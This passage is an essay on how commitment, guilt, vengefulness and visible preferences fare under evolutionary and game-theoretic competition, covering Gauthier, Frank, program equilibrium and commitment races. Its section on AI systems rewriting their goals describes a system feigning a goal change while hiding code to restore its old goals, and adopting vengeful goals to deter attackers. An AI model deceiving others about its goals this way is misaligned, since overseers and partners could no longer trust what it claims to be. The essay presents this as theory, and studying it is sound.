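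Group structure may matter more where culture is involved. Shared norms can make the members of a group more alike in behaviour than in genes, so groups with helpful norms may outcompete others. This could explain why humans are unusual. But neighbouring groups may also resemble and compete with one another, which makes it harder, though not impossible, for costly cooperation to evolve this way.

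Akdeniz and van Veelen's own explanation is that humans make a living by planning ahead and working together. One person often has to invest time, food or trust before another decides whether to repay it, as in the trust game. Commitment is valuable here, and they think it accounts for parts of human nature that the other theories leave out. For example, people want revenge even when it gains them nothing, worry about whether their friends are sincere, and care whether a friend would have helped them in an emergency that never happened.

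This argument shows more about how people behave than about how the behaviour evolved. Akdeniz and van Veelen deliberately set aside the problem of how a commitment becomes credible. They infer from refusals and repayments that evolution must have solved it, but still ask "how on earth did we manage to commit?" Evidence that committed people earned more than others would strengthen their case, since a habit can persist for other reasons.

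They also warn that commitment can evolve where it harms the common good. Suppose a man threatens to burn his neighbour's harvest, worth 10, unless the neighbour gives him a cow. He would lose 1 in time and risk by burning it, so in a single encounter a cold maximizer would not carry out the threat and would get nothing. A man whom everyone knows to be vindictive gets the cow. If the cow is worth 6 to the neighbour and 4 to him, he gains 4 while the two of them together lose 2. Selection would favour his vindictiveness just as it favours a reliable trustee's guilt.

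### What chimpanzees do

If commitment explains why humans refuse poor offers, animals without the same kind of joint projects should accept them. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a 2007 experiment by Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello. One chimpanzee chose between two fixed ways of dividing some raisins, and a second could accept the division or leave both with nothing. The responders accepted almost any offer that gave them some food, as cold maximizers would.

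This fits the theory, but many differences between humans and chimpanzees could account for it. People have language and norms about sharing, and they may take an offer as an insult when a chimpanzee would not. The result also does not show that chimpanzees never get angry or take revenge. In another experiment that year, the same researchers gave chimpanzees a rope that collapsed a table, putting the food on it out of another chimpanzee's reach. The chimpanzees pulled the rope far more often when the other one had stolen the food from them than when a human had moved it within its reach. So a disposition to retaliate against theft may be older than human joint projects, even if a disposition to refuse unfair offers is not.

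## The view that a good maximizer commits itself

In both arguments so far, an agent does not choose its disposition. But if honesty or vengefulness raises an agent's payoff, an agent that cares only about its payoff has a reason to become honest or vengeful. On this view, a good enough maximizer will commit itself whenever doing so raises its payoff, so there is no need to choose between cold maximizers and committed agents.

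The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was answering the "Foole" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who asks why people should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them more. Gauthier called an agent that reasons like the Foole a straightforward maximizer. A straightforward maximizer that wants material payoff is a cold maximizer. A constrained maximizer instead does its part in a fair and mutually beneficial plan, as long as it expects the others to do theirs. With anyone else, it behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

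David Hume's example of two farmers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how much constrained maximization demands. Their corn ripens a day apart, and both would gain by helping each other. But once the first farmer has his corn in, he has no reason to help the second. The second farmer foresees this and does not help today, so both lose their harvests. If the first farmer were a constrained maximizer and his neighbour knew it, the neighbour would help today and the first farmer would help tomorrow, although by then he would have nothing to gain.

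This differs from some philosophers' well-known argument that a player in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with an exact replica of itself because the replica will make the same choice. That argument gives the first farmer no reason to help, since he already knows that his neighbour has helped him.

### How accurately must agents read each other?

Gauthier called agents transparent if others can see their intentions perfectly, and translucent if others can judge those intentions better than by guessing. Constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones only if agents can read each other accurately enough. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows how accurate they must be. A player in that game starts with 1, gains 2 if the other player cooperates, and gives up 1 by cooperating.

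Suppose players meet at random and each reads the other's type correctly with probability $a$. Constrained maximizers cooperate with anyone they take to be constrained, and straightforward maximizers always defect. When two constrained maximizers meet, each cooperates with probability $a$, so each has an expected payoff of $1 + 2a - a = 1 + a$. The other expected payoffs follow the same way.

| | Partner is constrained | Partner is straightforward |
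|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer earns | $1 + a$ | $a$ |
| Straightforward maximizer earns | $3 - 2a$ | $1$ |

If a share $h$ of the population is constrained, constrained maximizers average $a + h$ and straightforward ones average $1 + 2h(1-a)$. Constrained maximizers therefore do better when

$$a > \frac{1+h}{1+2h}$$

The break-even accuracy is two thirds if almost everyone is constrained, 75% if half the population is, and 92% if only a tenth is. Guessing would be right half the time. In a population of constrained maximizers, the break-even accuracy would fall to 56% if cooperating still took 1 from the cooperator but gave the other player 5.

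With an accuracy of 90%, constrained maximizers spread only once they make up more than 12.5% of the population. Below that, they meet too few of their own kind to offset the times they trust the wrong partner. Frank's honest people could spread from much smaller numbers because those with unmistakable signals sought one another out. But once most people were honest, they stopped checking their partners, which allowed cheats to return. Constrained maximizers above the 12.5% threshold take over the whole population, because reading a partner takes no effort in this model and so nobody stops doing it.

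Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still found the argument defective. He argued that the argument may apply only to a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above has the same weakness, because it treats $h$ as given. If the other agents are also choosing their dispositions, and each expects the rest to stay straightforward, nobody gains by becoming constrained.

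### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

The payoffs in the table also depend on constrained maximizers doing what they intended to do. When tomorrow comes, Hume's first farmer would still be better off staying at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for any theory in which players show each other their intentions: why should anyone expect a player to carry out an intention if the player would do better by ignoring it?

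Gauthier replied that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Critics, including the philosopher Derek Parfit, have denied this. Suppose someone offers a woman 10,000 euros to take a pill that will make her throw her phone into a river that evening. It may be rational for her to take the pill, but it doesn't follow that throwing the phone away is rational once she has the money.

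The critics seem right about this, but the point matters more to a theory of rationality than to a theory of competition. If the pill works, she gains 10,000 euros and loses a phone, whether or not philosophers call the throw rational. A theory of competition needs to establish whether agents have anything like the pill. Gauthier described the disposition and showed why an agent would want it, but an agent can want to be someone who keeps promises without having a way to become one.

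The game theorist Ken Binmore made a more technical objection in 1994. Ross and Dumouchel (2004) endorse it in *Emotions as Strategic Signals* and summarize it as the claim that games that allow constrained maximization make no consistent mathematical sense. Problems can arise when each player's move depends on the other's. If one player's strategy is to copy the other, and the other's is to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. If both players copy each other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their strategies don't determine which.

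Nigel Howard had found a way around this by arranging conditional strategies in levels. At the first level, a player cooperates or defects. At the second, one player may choose a rule for responding to the other's move, such as "imitate". At the third, the other player may choose a rule for responding to that rule. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if one player imitates and the other cooperates only with an imitator. This makes the mathematics consistent, but does not explain how the players come to be at different levels or why they stick to their rules.

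Ross and Dumouchel apply Binmore's objection to Frank's theory of emotions, which they argue is constrained maximization in another form and fails for the same reason. In their view, emotions are social signals that help people settle which game they are playing. Such signals can commit people in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, such as two hunters deciding whether to hunt a stag together or hares alone, each does best to cooperate if the other does. Neither is tempted to cheat, so each only needs to know that the other will hunt the stag.

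Frank can reply that guilt changes the game for the person who feels it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player earns 3 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by cooperating. If cheating a cooperator brings guilt as bad as losing 1.5, the player values that defection at only 1.5 and prefers to cooperate. Two such players are in an assurance game, although their material payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma. Described this way, Frank's theory requires people whose preferences differ from their material payoffs, rather than a rational player who acts against its own preferences. It also requires an explanation of how such people survive among others who could copy their signals.

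Peter Danielson, a philosopher who modelled Gauthier's agents as computer programs, avoided the problem of intentions in a similar way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he treated a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player. A designer chooses the algorithm before the game, and it then runs as written. This explains why the agent keeps to its strategy, but only for agents that have a designer or can design themselves.

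Danielson's programs could read and run one another, so if each had to determine the other's move before choosing its own, they could loop forever. He wrote an approximate constrained maximizer that cooperates with its own copies, but it still cannot choose a move against some possible opponents.

### Maximizers would exploit the generous

Danielson also found a disposition that earns more than Gauthier's constrained maximizer. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it, including someone who would cooperate regardless. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with players who would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, earning 3 from each where a constrained maximizer earns 2. Against defectors, constrained maximizers and its own kind, it earns the same as a constrained maximizer.

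Suppose a population contains equal numbers of reciprocal cooperators, constrained maximizers and unconditional cooperators, and all of them read each other perfectly. Reciprocal cooperators earn 2.33 on average, constrained maximizers 2 and unconditional cooperators 1.33. If each type grows in proportion to its payoff, the next generation is 41% reciprocal cooperators, 35% constrained maximizers and 24% unconditional cooperators. Reciprocal cooperators keep gaining until there are no unconditional cooperators left to exploit. The two remaining types then earn the same.

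Gauthier recommended constrained maximization because it yields higher payoffs, but by that standard an agent choosing its own disposition should prefer Danielson's, which cooperates with partners who can punish it and exploits those who never would.

Cooperators that differ in this way may also compete with one another. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) built evolutionary models to test a conjecture by Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan that few kinds of reciprocator would survive such competition. He found that reciprocity is necessary but not sufficient for the best possible cooperation. In some runs, agents raced for what he called the "moral high ground". In others, preferences went through unstable cycles, or some cooperators did better than the rest by exploiting them. So even if maximizers commit themselves to reciprocate, they may not settle on one stable set of commitments.

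### AI systems that rewrite their goals

People cannot simply decide to feel guilt, but an AI system that can edit its own code might be able to give itself a new disposition. Ordinarily, it would have good reason to leave its goals alone. A system whose goal is to make paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, and it would make fewer if its goal were to make thumbtacks. Omohundro expected AI systems to protect their goals for this reason, but he allowed an exception for threats. To deter a possible attacker, a system might add a goal of taking revenge even at the expense of its other goals, and let the attacker see that it had done so.

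The added goal would protect the system as Jones's temper protects his briefcase in Frank's example. The system does better even by its original goals if the change prevents an attack, but the change can prevent one only if the attacker believes it is real.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop this exception into a general prediction. The thesis in their title holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They give three conditions that would account for most cases in which an AI system would want to change its goals:

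1. It expects to do better by its old goals if it changes them.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can at least partly observe what its goals are.

Miller and colleagues point out that an agent's power to rewrite itself makes reputation a weaker substitute for such changes. An agent that expects many future dealings already has a reason to keep its word. But one that can rewrite itself loses less by cheating now, because it can later win back trust by visibly making itself honest. Others will therefore rely less on its reputation. They may also distrust a system that could have made itself honest and has not done so.

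Complete honesty can leave an agent worse off, though. In one of their examples, an AI system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if it cannot tell which it faces. A system that everyone knows cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the defender loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, the honest system loses 50 on average. A system that everyone knows to be a liar cannot convince the attacker of anything, so the attacker raids the fields and the system loses only 20.

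Changing goals also carries a risk that posting a bond does not. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Giving in may be worthwhile under their new goals because it would produce more thumbtacks. If they do, the former paperclip maximizer ends up hating paperclips after two willing changes. To prevent this, its first change should have ruled out any later change that its original goals would oppose.

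A system would often serve its original goals even better by only pretending to change. It might hide code that will restore the old goals later. Partners would then have to look for such code, and so would the changed system, because it would no longer aim to restore its old goals. The effort these searches take, and the doubt that remains after them, reduce what the system gains by changing.

Miller and colleagues think that how much a system would change its goals depends on the competition. A system with no serious rivals has no reason to change them, while one with a few powerful rivals would probably change them somewhat. Under extreme competition, many systems have the same technology, any of them will die if it falls slightly behind, and they have no agreement to limit the competition. Miller and colleagues predict that these systems would converge on almost the same goals, because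 each could gain a little by giving less weight to what it originally wanted and more to whatever makes others treat it well, and any that held back would not survive.

Their model assumes that more of this weight always brings more resources. That makes sense if agents choose their partners, because an ally who cares slightly more about loyalty gets chosen over one who cares slightly less, but it makes less sense if partners are fixed. In the trust game, a trustee needs only enough guilt to outweigh the 4 euros it returns, and any further guilt earns it nothing. So a paperclip maximizer that reliably keeps its promises but otherwise still wants paperclips might survive extreme competition.

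The prediction also differs from Carlsmith's worry about locusts, which win by consuming resources faster than anyone else. The systems in this prediction survive by getting others to trust or fear them. Goals that inspire trust or fear are an advantage only if the survivors depend on dealing with one another, and a system that can take what it needs doesn't depend on that.

### Programs that read each other's code

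Software has an unusual way to prove what it will do, because one program can read another's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf. Each program reads the other's code before it acts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes Tennenholtz's solution to a prisoner's dilemma that the players meet only once. It takes two lines:

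```
If the other program is an exact copy of this one, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
```

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This holds even if both players care only about their own payoffs. The program still cooperates at the moment of choice, when defecting would bring 3, because it can only follow its code.

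The solution is fragile, because a program with the same behaviour but one extra space in its code is not an exact copy. Oesterheld proposed a program that responds to behaviour instead. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. Two such programs do not loop forever, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and all the others copy it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* later extended this approach to a much wider range of outcomes, but also proved that simulation cannot achieve everything Tennenholtz's method can unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

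Visible code makes commitments credible, but it doesn't determine which commitments the players will make. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone, which in this game is 1. For example, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, with both set to defect if either departs from this arrangement. The less cooperative player then averages 2.4 and the other 1.2. Both do better than if they both defected, but each would prefer the larger share. If each submits a program that defects unless its own player gets that share, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Researchers have since had language models play games with visible code, so the problem now arises outside theory.

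### The race to commit first

The danger is clearer in bargaining. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars or get nothing. An agent that would hate to accept less than 80 will probably get 80 from a flexible partner, who prefers 20 to nothing. If both agents have made themselves this way, they get nothing.

Each agent therefore wants to bind itself before the other does, and AI researchers call the result a commitment race. Suppose that each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to bind itself to demand 80 or to stay flexible, and that two flexible agents split the money equally. If the other agent binds itself with probability $x$, the two options pay the same when

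$$80(1-x) = 20x + 50(1-x)$$

This gives $x = 0.6$. If both agents bind themselves with this probability, neither can gain by changing its own behaviour. They carry out incompatible threats in 36% of their negotiations and earn an average of 32 dollars each, whereas two flexible agents would earn 50 each. Game theorists call a game with this structure hawk-dove, or chicken.

Racing to commit first makes this worse, because an agent that waits to learn about its rival may find that the rival has already committed itself. This rewards committing early, even though the agent may not yet know what it will face. Faster calculation doesn't remove the problem if both sides get faster.

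An agent could try to protect itself by committing to refuse any share below $50. A maximizer that learned of this before making its own commitment would not bind itself to demand $80. But one that was already bound could not back down, and both agents would get nothing. Agents may also disagree about which demands deserve a refusal. Miller and colleagues observe that it is hard to define blackmail so that it covers the demand for $80 but not a reasonable request for $50, or a café's refusal to sell a latte for less than $3.95. Programs that read each other's code could agree to split evenly whenever both would otherwise insist on more, but they would first have to recognize each other's rules as compatible.

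### Is the result still a cold maximizer?

Whether this view is right depends on how the agent binds itself. Suppose a trustee deposits 5 euros with a lawyer and forfeits them if it returns less than 4 euros to the trustor. When the money arrives, returning 4 euros costs less than forfeiting 5, so a cold maximizer will return them. The poacher whose partner had fitted an alarm to the truck was in the same position. Such arrangements require an outsider or a device that can detect what happened and impose the penalty.

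Where nothing of the kind exists, the agent has to become one that returns the money at a loss. It is then no longer a cold maximizer, even if it changed for purely selfish reasons. So if agents can easily change themselves and others can check that they have, a population that starts out as all cold maximizers may end up with none.

Defenders of the third view could accept this and say that maximization still produced the commitments. The remaining dispute is over which commitments the agents end up with. A maximizer choosing its own disposition has no reason to be honest with those who cannot tell whether it is honest, and it has a reason to exploit those who cooperate unconditionally. Guilt that arose in another way need not contain these exceptions. A trustor who cannot read the trustee's code would do better with a trustee who feels guilty about cheating anyone than with such a maximizer.

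## Whether others can see an agent's preferences

A vengeful disposition deters others only if they notice it, whether a person was born with it or a maximizer adopted it. Economists have studied how much this matters by letting preferences compete. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari published a model in which every agent chooses rationally, but selection determines what agents want. An agent that enjoys revenge takes it whenever the pleasure outweighs the material loss. How common such agents become depends only on their material payoffs, which exclude this pleasure. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach because selection acts on behaviour only through preferences.

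*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes two timescales in such models. In the short run, preferences stay fixed, and agents settle into an equilibrium in which each satisfies its own preferences as well as it can, given what the others do. In the long run, the preferences that bring the highest material payoffs in those equilibria spread. The same rule applies to cold maximizers, whose preferences match their material payoffs.

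Güth and Yaari found that reciprocity was evolutionarily stable in a simple two-player game where each player knew what the other wanted. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the method to people who retaliate even though it is too late to prevent the damage. He showed that mutants with an incentive to retaliate can have more reproductive success than those without one.

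### Hidden preferences

If nobody can see what anyone else wants, the population is very large, and agents meet at random, then a rare mutant almost always meets residents, who treat it exactly as they treat one another. The general case for cold maximizers assumed this. In equilibrium, cold residents already make the most profitable reply to one another, so a mutant that acts differently cannot earn more than they do. If residents of another type have preferences that lead them to make a less profitable reply, a mutant that makes a more profitable one will earn more than they do and spread. Anger and guilt can only lower an agent's payoff here, because others cannot see who has them and so cannot respond with fear or trust.

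Several theorems make this precise. According to Alger and Weibull's survey, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that, in two-player games with finitely many actions, a stable population must behave as cold maximizers would in equilibrium. Alger and Weibull themselves proved that, in games where actions can vary continuously, cold maximizers are evolutionarily stable against every type that behaves differently, and every such type is unstable. Ok and Vega-Redondo studied finite populations in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001) and found that the result holds in many settings once the population is large enough. In a small population, an agent may still get ahead by hurting its rivals, as in Schaffer's model of firms.

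The words "behaves differently" matter because a mutant with different preferences can still act like everyone else. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices don't match. In a population of cold maximizers who all choose A, a mutant committed to A whatever happens earns the same 2 as everyone else, so selection does not remove it.

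A population of cold maximizers can also be stable while earning less than it could. If they all choose B, each gets 1. Each would get 2 if they all chose A, but a mutant that chooses A alone gets nothing. The theorems establish that other types cannot displace cold maximizers under these conditions, and this can hold even when everyone earns half of what they could.

### Cooperators who recognize one another

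When preferences are visible, cold maximizers lose this protection. Alger and Weibull show why with a prisoner's dilemma in which players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. They add a mutant that values mutual cooperation at 7 and every other outcome at its material payoff. The mutant prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, because defecting would get it only 4, but it prefers to defect against a defector, because it then gets 1 instead of 0.

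A cold maximizer always defects, so the mutant defects against it and both get 1. But two mutants can recognize each other and cooperate, which brings them 2 each. If mutants make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, they average

$$(1-\varepsilon) \cdot 1 + \varepsilon \cdot 2 = 1 + \varepsilon$$

while cold maximizers get 1. With mutants at 1% of the population the difference is only 0.01, but it grows as they spread. If two mutants fail to coordinate and both defect, they do no worse than the residents.

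This mutant is similar to Gauthier's constrained maximizer, but it can spread however few there are at first, because it reads others perfectly and never cooperates with the wrong partner.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved more generally that when preferences are visible, only efficient behaviour can be stable in two-player games with finitely many actions. Behaviour is efficient if no other way of playing would give everyone a higher payoff if everyone adopted it. If residents play inefficiently, a mutant can play against them as they play against each other, and do better when it meets its own kind. Mutants who choose A with one another could therefore invade the population stuck on B.

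The mutant above is easy to exploit, which weakens the argument that visibility favours cooperation. Suppose another agent visibly cooperates 30% of the time, whoever it meets. The mutant values cooperating with this agent at $0.3 \times 7 = 2.1$ and defecting at $0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 1 = 1.9$, so it cooperates. On average, it earns 0.6 and the other agent earns 3.4.

A less enthusiastic cooperator would be safer. If it valued mutual cooperation at 4.1 instead of 7, it would cooperate only with partners who cooperated more than 91% of the time. An exploiter could then earn at most about 2.2, barely more than the 2 that honest cooperators get from one another.

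### Known hawks

In the hawk-dove game, which underlies the race to commit first, a visible commitment can spread because it makes others give way. When two agents want the same prize, a hawk fights for it, while a dove shares it with another dove but yields to a hawk.

| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Playing hawk earns | −1 | 4 |
| Playing dove earns | 0 | 2 |

When neither of two cold maximizers can tell what the other will do, each plays hawk two thirds of the time in equilibrium. At that rate, hawk and dove each earn 2/3 on average.

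Now suppose a mutant appears that always plays hawk, whatever its payoff, and everyone can see this. A cold maximizer who meets it does best to play dove, since getting nothing is better than losing 1. The mutant therefore earns 4 from nearly everyone it meets, six times what the residents earn from each other.

As hawks become more common, they meet one another more often and fight. If hawks make up a share $\mu$ of the population, they average $4(1-\mu) - \mu$. Cold maximizers get nothing from hawks and 2/3 from one another, so they average $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\mu)$. The two are equal when

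$$4 - 5\mu = \tfrac{2}{3}(1-\mu)$$

which gives $\mu = 10/13$. Just over three quarters of the population are then hawks, and both types earn 2/13, or about 0.15. When all were cold maximizers, they earned 0.67. The share of meetings that end in a fight has risen from 44% to 62%.

Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1995 that such a mixture is stable if the only possible types are hawks, doves and cold maximizers. A committed dove does worst in it. Hawks play hawk against everyone, and cold maximizers play hawk against a known dove because that earns 4 rather than 2, so the dove gets nothing from either. Alger and Weibull call playing hawk a "bully" strategy, meaning that it earns more against its best reply than the best reply earns against it. In any game with such a strategy, a population of only cold maximizers is unstable if preferences are visible.

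The mixture would not survive a mutant that treated hawks and cold maximizers as a cold maximizer does but shared with its own kind. Such a mutant would earn 2 from its own kind instead of 2/3, and would spread. So a population may leave the mixture if it produces enough different types for this mutant to appear.

### Altruism and spite by degrees

Both examples involve a choice between two actions. Many dealings are a matter of how much effort to make or how much to take, and here even a small visible concern for the other party can change what the other party does. Helmut Bester and Werner Güth studied such a game in 1998. An agent that chooses $x$ while its partner chooses $y$ earns

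$$\pi(x,y) = (b-x)x + cxy$$

where $b$ is positive and $c$ lies between −1 and 1. If $c$ is positive, one can think of two people on a shared project, where each one's work makes the other's more productive. If $c$ is negative, one can think of two people who fish in the same lake.

Each agent maximizes $\lambda$ times its own payoff plus $(1-\lambda)$ times its partner's. A cold maximizer has $\lambda = 1$, an altruist has a lower value, and an agent with a higher value is spiteful, because it gives its partner's payoff a negative weight. The best choice for an agent with weight $\lambda$ is

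$$x = \frac{b}{2} + \frac{c}{2\lambda}\,y$$

When $c$ is positive, an altruist works harder than a cold maximizer would. The cold partner sees this coming and also works harder, since effort has become more productive. Selection then settles on the weight

$$\lambda^* = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the stable weight is 0.75. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner is cold | Partner is altruistic |
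|---|---|---|
| Cold maximizer earns | 0.444 | 0.465 |
| Altruist earns | 0.446 | 0.469 |

A rare altruist meets almost nobody but cold maximizers, and it still earns slightly more than they do on average. Its extra effort lowers its payoff by 0.0037 when the partner's effort is held constant, but the partner's response raises it by 0.0055. The cold partner earns even more from the encounter, 0.465, but nearly all cold maximizers meet one another and earn 0.444.

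Altruists prosper here because of how cold maximizers respond to them, so they do not depend on meeting other altruists, as the cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma did. Only moderate altruism has this effect. An agent that cared as much about its partner's payoff as about its own would earn 0.429 when paired with a cold maximizer, less than a cold maximizer earns with another.

When $c$ is negative, competition favours spite for the same reason. Suppose $b = 1$ and $c = -0.5$, so the stable weight is 1.25. A spiteful agent fishes more than the most profitable amount because it also values harming the other agent. A cold maximizer responds by fishing less. The spiteful agent then earns 0.1607, more than the 0.1600 that cold maximizers earn when they meet each other, and the cold maximizer earns 0.156. Once all agents are spiteful, each earns 0.156.

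Bester and Güth missed this because their model allowed altruism but not spite. They concluded that pure self-interest was stable for negative $c$. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov each pointed out in 2000 that it is not stable once spiteful agents can appear. Which preferences win can therefore depend heavily on which ones the model includes.

Alger and Weibull found the same pattern in a broader class of games. Visible altruism spreads when extra effort by one side makes effort more worthwhile for the other, and visible spite spreads when it makes the other's effort less worthwhile. They suggest that people who lived by hunting big game in teams may have evolved more altruism than people who gathered scarce roots and berries, but this is a conjecture from the model, offered without evidence from actual groups.

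When others can see an agent's preferences, selection therefore favours committed agents, whether or not they are kind. A known hawk and a known altruist both do better than the cold maximizers around them because others recognize their dispositions and respond in ways that benefit them. This advantage doesn't depend on whether the others gain or lose by responding that way.

A disposition that helps an agent in one game can hurt it in another. The altruist with a weight of 0.75 gains 0.0018 over cold maximizers in the project, but at the lake it would earn 0.157 and fall behind them by 0.0030. An agent that spent half its time at each would do better as a cold maximizer. Most of these models assume that the game never changes. Alger and Weibull say that changing conditions should intuitively favour flexible maximizers, but that intuition is not enough to settle the question.

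### In almost every game, some distortion pays

The models so far each consider one game and a few types, so a sceptic could suspect that their inventors picked convenient cases. To answer this, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, considered any way of distorting an agent's preferences away from its material payoff, including altruism, spite, overconfidence and a concern for status. Each distortion comes in degrees, and a cold maximizer has zero distortion.

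They proved that in almost every game, and for almost every such distortion, an agent facing a cold maximizer earns more with some degree of distortion than with none. They also proved that the population will not converge to cold maximizers under any selection process of a standard kind, in which better-paid types grow faster.

Let $\tau$ be the degree of distortion. A small change in it affects an agent's payoff in two ways:

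$$\frac{d\pi}{d\tau} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{d\tau} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{d\tau}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the agent's own changed behaviour, and the second is the indirect effect of its opponent's response. A cold maximizer has already chosen the $x$ that gives it the highest payoff against its opponent's $y$, so a small change in $x$ barely affects that payoff, and the first term is zero. The second term is almost never exactly zero. If it is positive, a small amount of the distortion raises the agent's payoff, and if it is negative, a small distortion in the opposite direction does.

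If the altruist in the project raised its effort by half as much, its direct loss would fall to a quarter, but its gain from the partner's response would fall only to about half. As the distortion shrinks, the loss falls much faster than the gain.

"Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that a game and a distortion picked at random have zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, such as $c = 0$ in Bester and Güth's game. In that case neither agent's choice affects the other, so a distortion has no use and cold maximization does best.

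The theorem also has assumptions that many real dealings violate. Players must be able to see each other's preferences, and the equilibrium must not lie at the limit of what a player can do. Actions and payoffs must also vary smoothly, which rules out a choice between yes and no. In the ultimatum game, a responder who would pay 20 cents to punish an insulting offer will still accept 1 euro, so the proposer has no reason to treat that responder differently from one who cares only about money. Anger affects the offer only if it is strong enough to change the responder's answer. Indefinitely repeated games are another difficulty, because they usually have so many equilibria that the effect of a slight distortion depends on which one the players are in.

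Under those assumptions, the theorem is a serious problem for Friedman's argument that competition justifies treating agents as payoff-maximizers. But it doesn't determine which distortion will prevail or how large it will be, and the advantage may be tiny. In the project it was less than half of one percent. An agent that made itself slightly altruistic for such a gain might lose more in making the change visible than it gained from the change.

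### How visible must preferences be?

Real agents usually have some idea of what others want, without being sure. How visible a disposition must be for competition to favour it depends on how much payoff an agent loses by having it when nobody notices.

A hawk needs almost no recognition to do better than the resident cold maximizers. A maximizer that fails to recognize the hawk plays hawk two thirds of the time, as it would against anyone, and the hawk then averages 2/3, the same as the residents. When a maximizer does recognize it, the hawk gets 4. If only one resident in a hundred recognized it, a rare hawk would average 0.70 and the residents 0.67.

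The altruist needs to be recognized more often. Suppose its cold partner recognizes it in some meetings and mistakes it for another cold maximizer in the rest, and the altruist knows which is happening. An altruist that puts a weight of 0.75 on its own payoff earns 0.0018 more than a cold maximizer when it is recognized and 0.0031 less when it isn't, so it must be recognized in at least 63% of meetings to do better overall. With a weight of 0.95, it would need recognition in only 10% of meetings, because its extra effort lowers its payoff so little. Partial visibility reduces how much altruism is advantageous, but does not by itself remove the advantage.

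Heifetz and colleagues proved that the population still does not converge to cold maximizers when agents see each other's preferences with some noise. In their model, two agents compete, and each may overestimate the return on its own actions. Each receives a signal of the other's overconfidence, with a random error up to some limit. The limit matters because an overconfident agent will sometimes give off a signal too strong for any cold maximizer to have produced. If the error had no limit and the signals carried no information, the result for hidden preferences would apply again. Overconfidence also survived in a version where agents could misrepresent themselves but lost more of their payoff for bigger lies.

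This is an example, not a general theorem. When players receive noisy signals, a game usually has many equilibria close together, and a slight distortion may help in one and hurt in another. Heifetz and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a game with only one equilibrium. There is therefore much less proof for partial visibility than for full visibility or none.

How well agents see each other may also change under selection. *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) models agents who differ in their preferences and in how well informed they are. Under some conditions the model has exactly one resting point at which all the types are present. If selection also acts on how well informed agents are, the population circles this point without settling there. In Frank's model, too, cheats return once people stop checking their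 partners.

### When like meets like

Everything so far assumes that agents meet at random. In practice, agents often deal with relatives and neighbours, so a rare type meets its own kind more often than it would by chance. This changes the result for hidden preferences, even if agents don't recognize one another.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency with a number $\sigma$, which for a very rare mutant is the probability that its partner is also a mutant. It is zero when meetings are random. For two siblings it is one half if each takes a preference from one of their parents at random. A rare mutant that does $y$ among residents who do $\hat{x}$ then earns

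$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(y,\hat{x}) + \sigma\,\pi(y,y)$$

on average. Alger and Weibull proved that selection favours residents who maximize exactly this quantity. Such residents are already doing what would pay a rare mutant best, so no mutant that behaves differently can do better.

These residents put some weight on their own payoff and some on what they would earn if the other person acted as they do. Alger and Weibull see this as a mixture of selfishness and Kantian morality, with $\sigma$ as the weight on morality. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on rules they could wish everyone to follow. Unlike an altruist, such an agent gives no weight to the other person's payoff as such.

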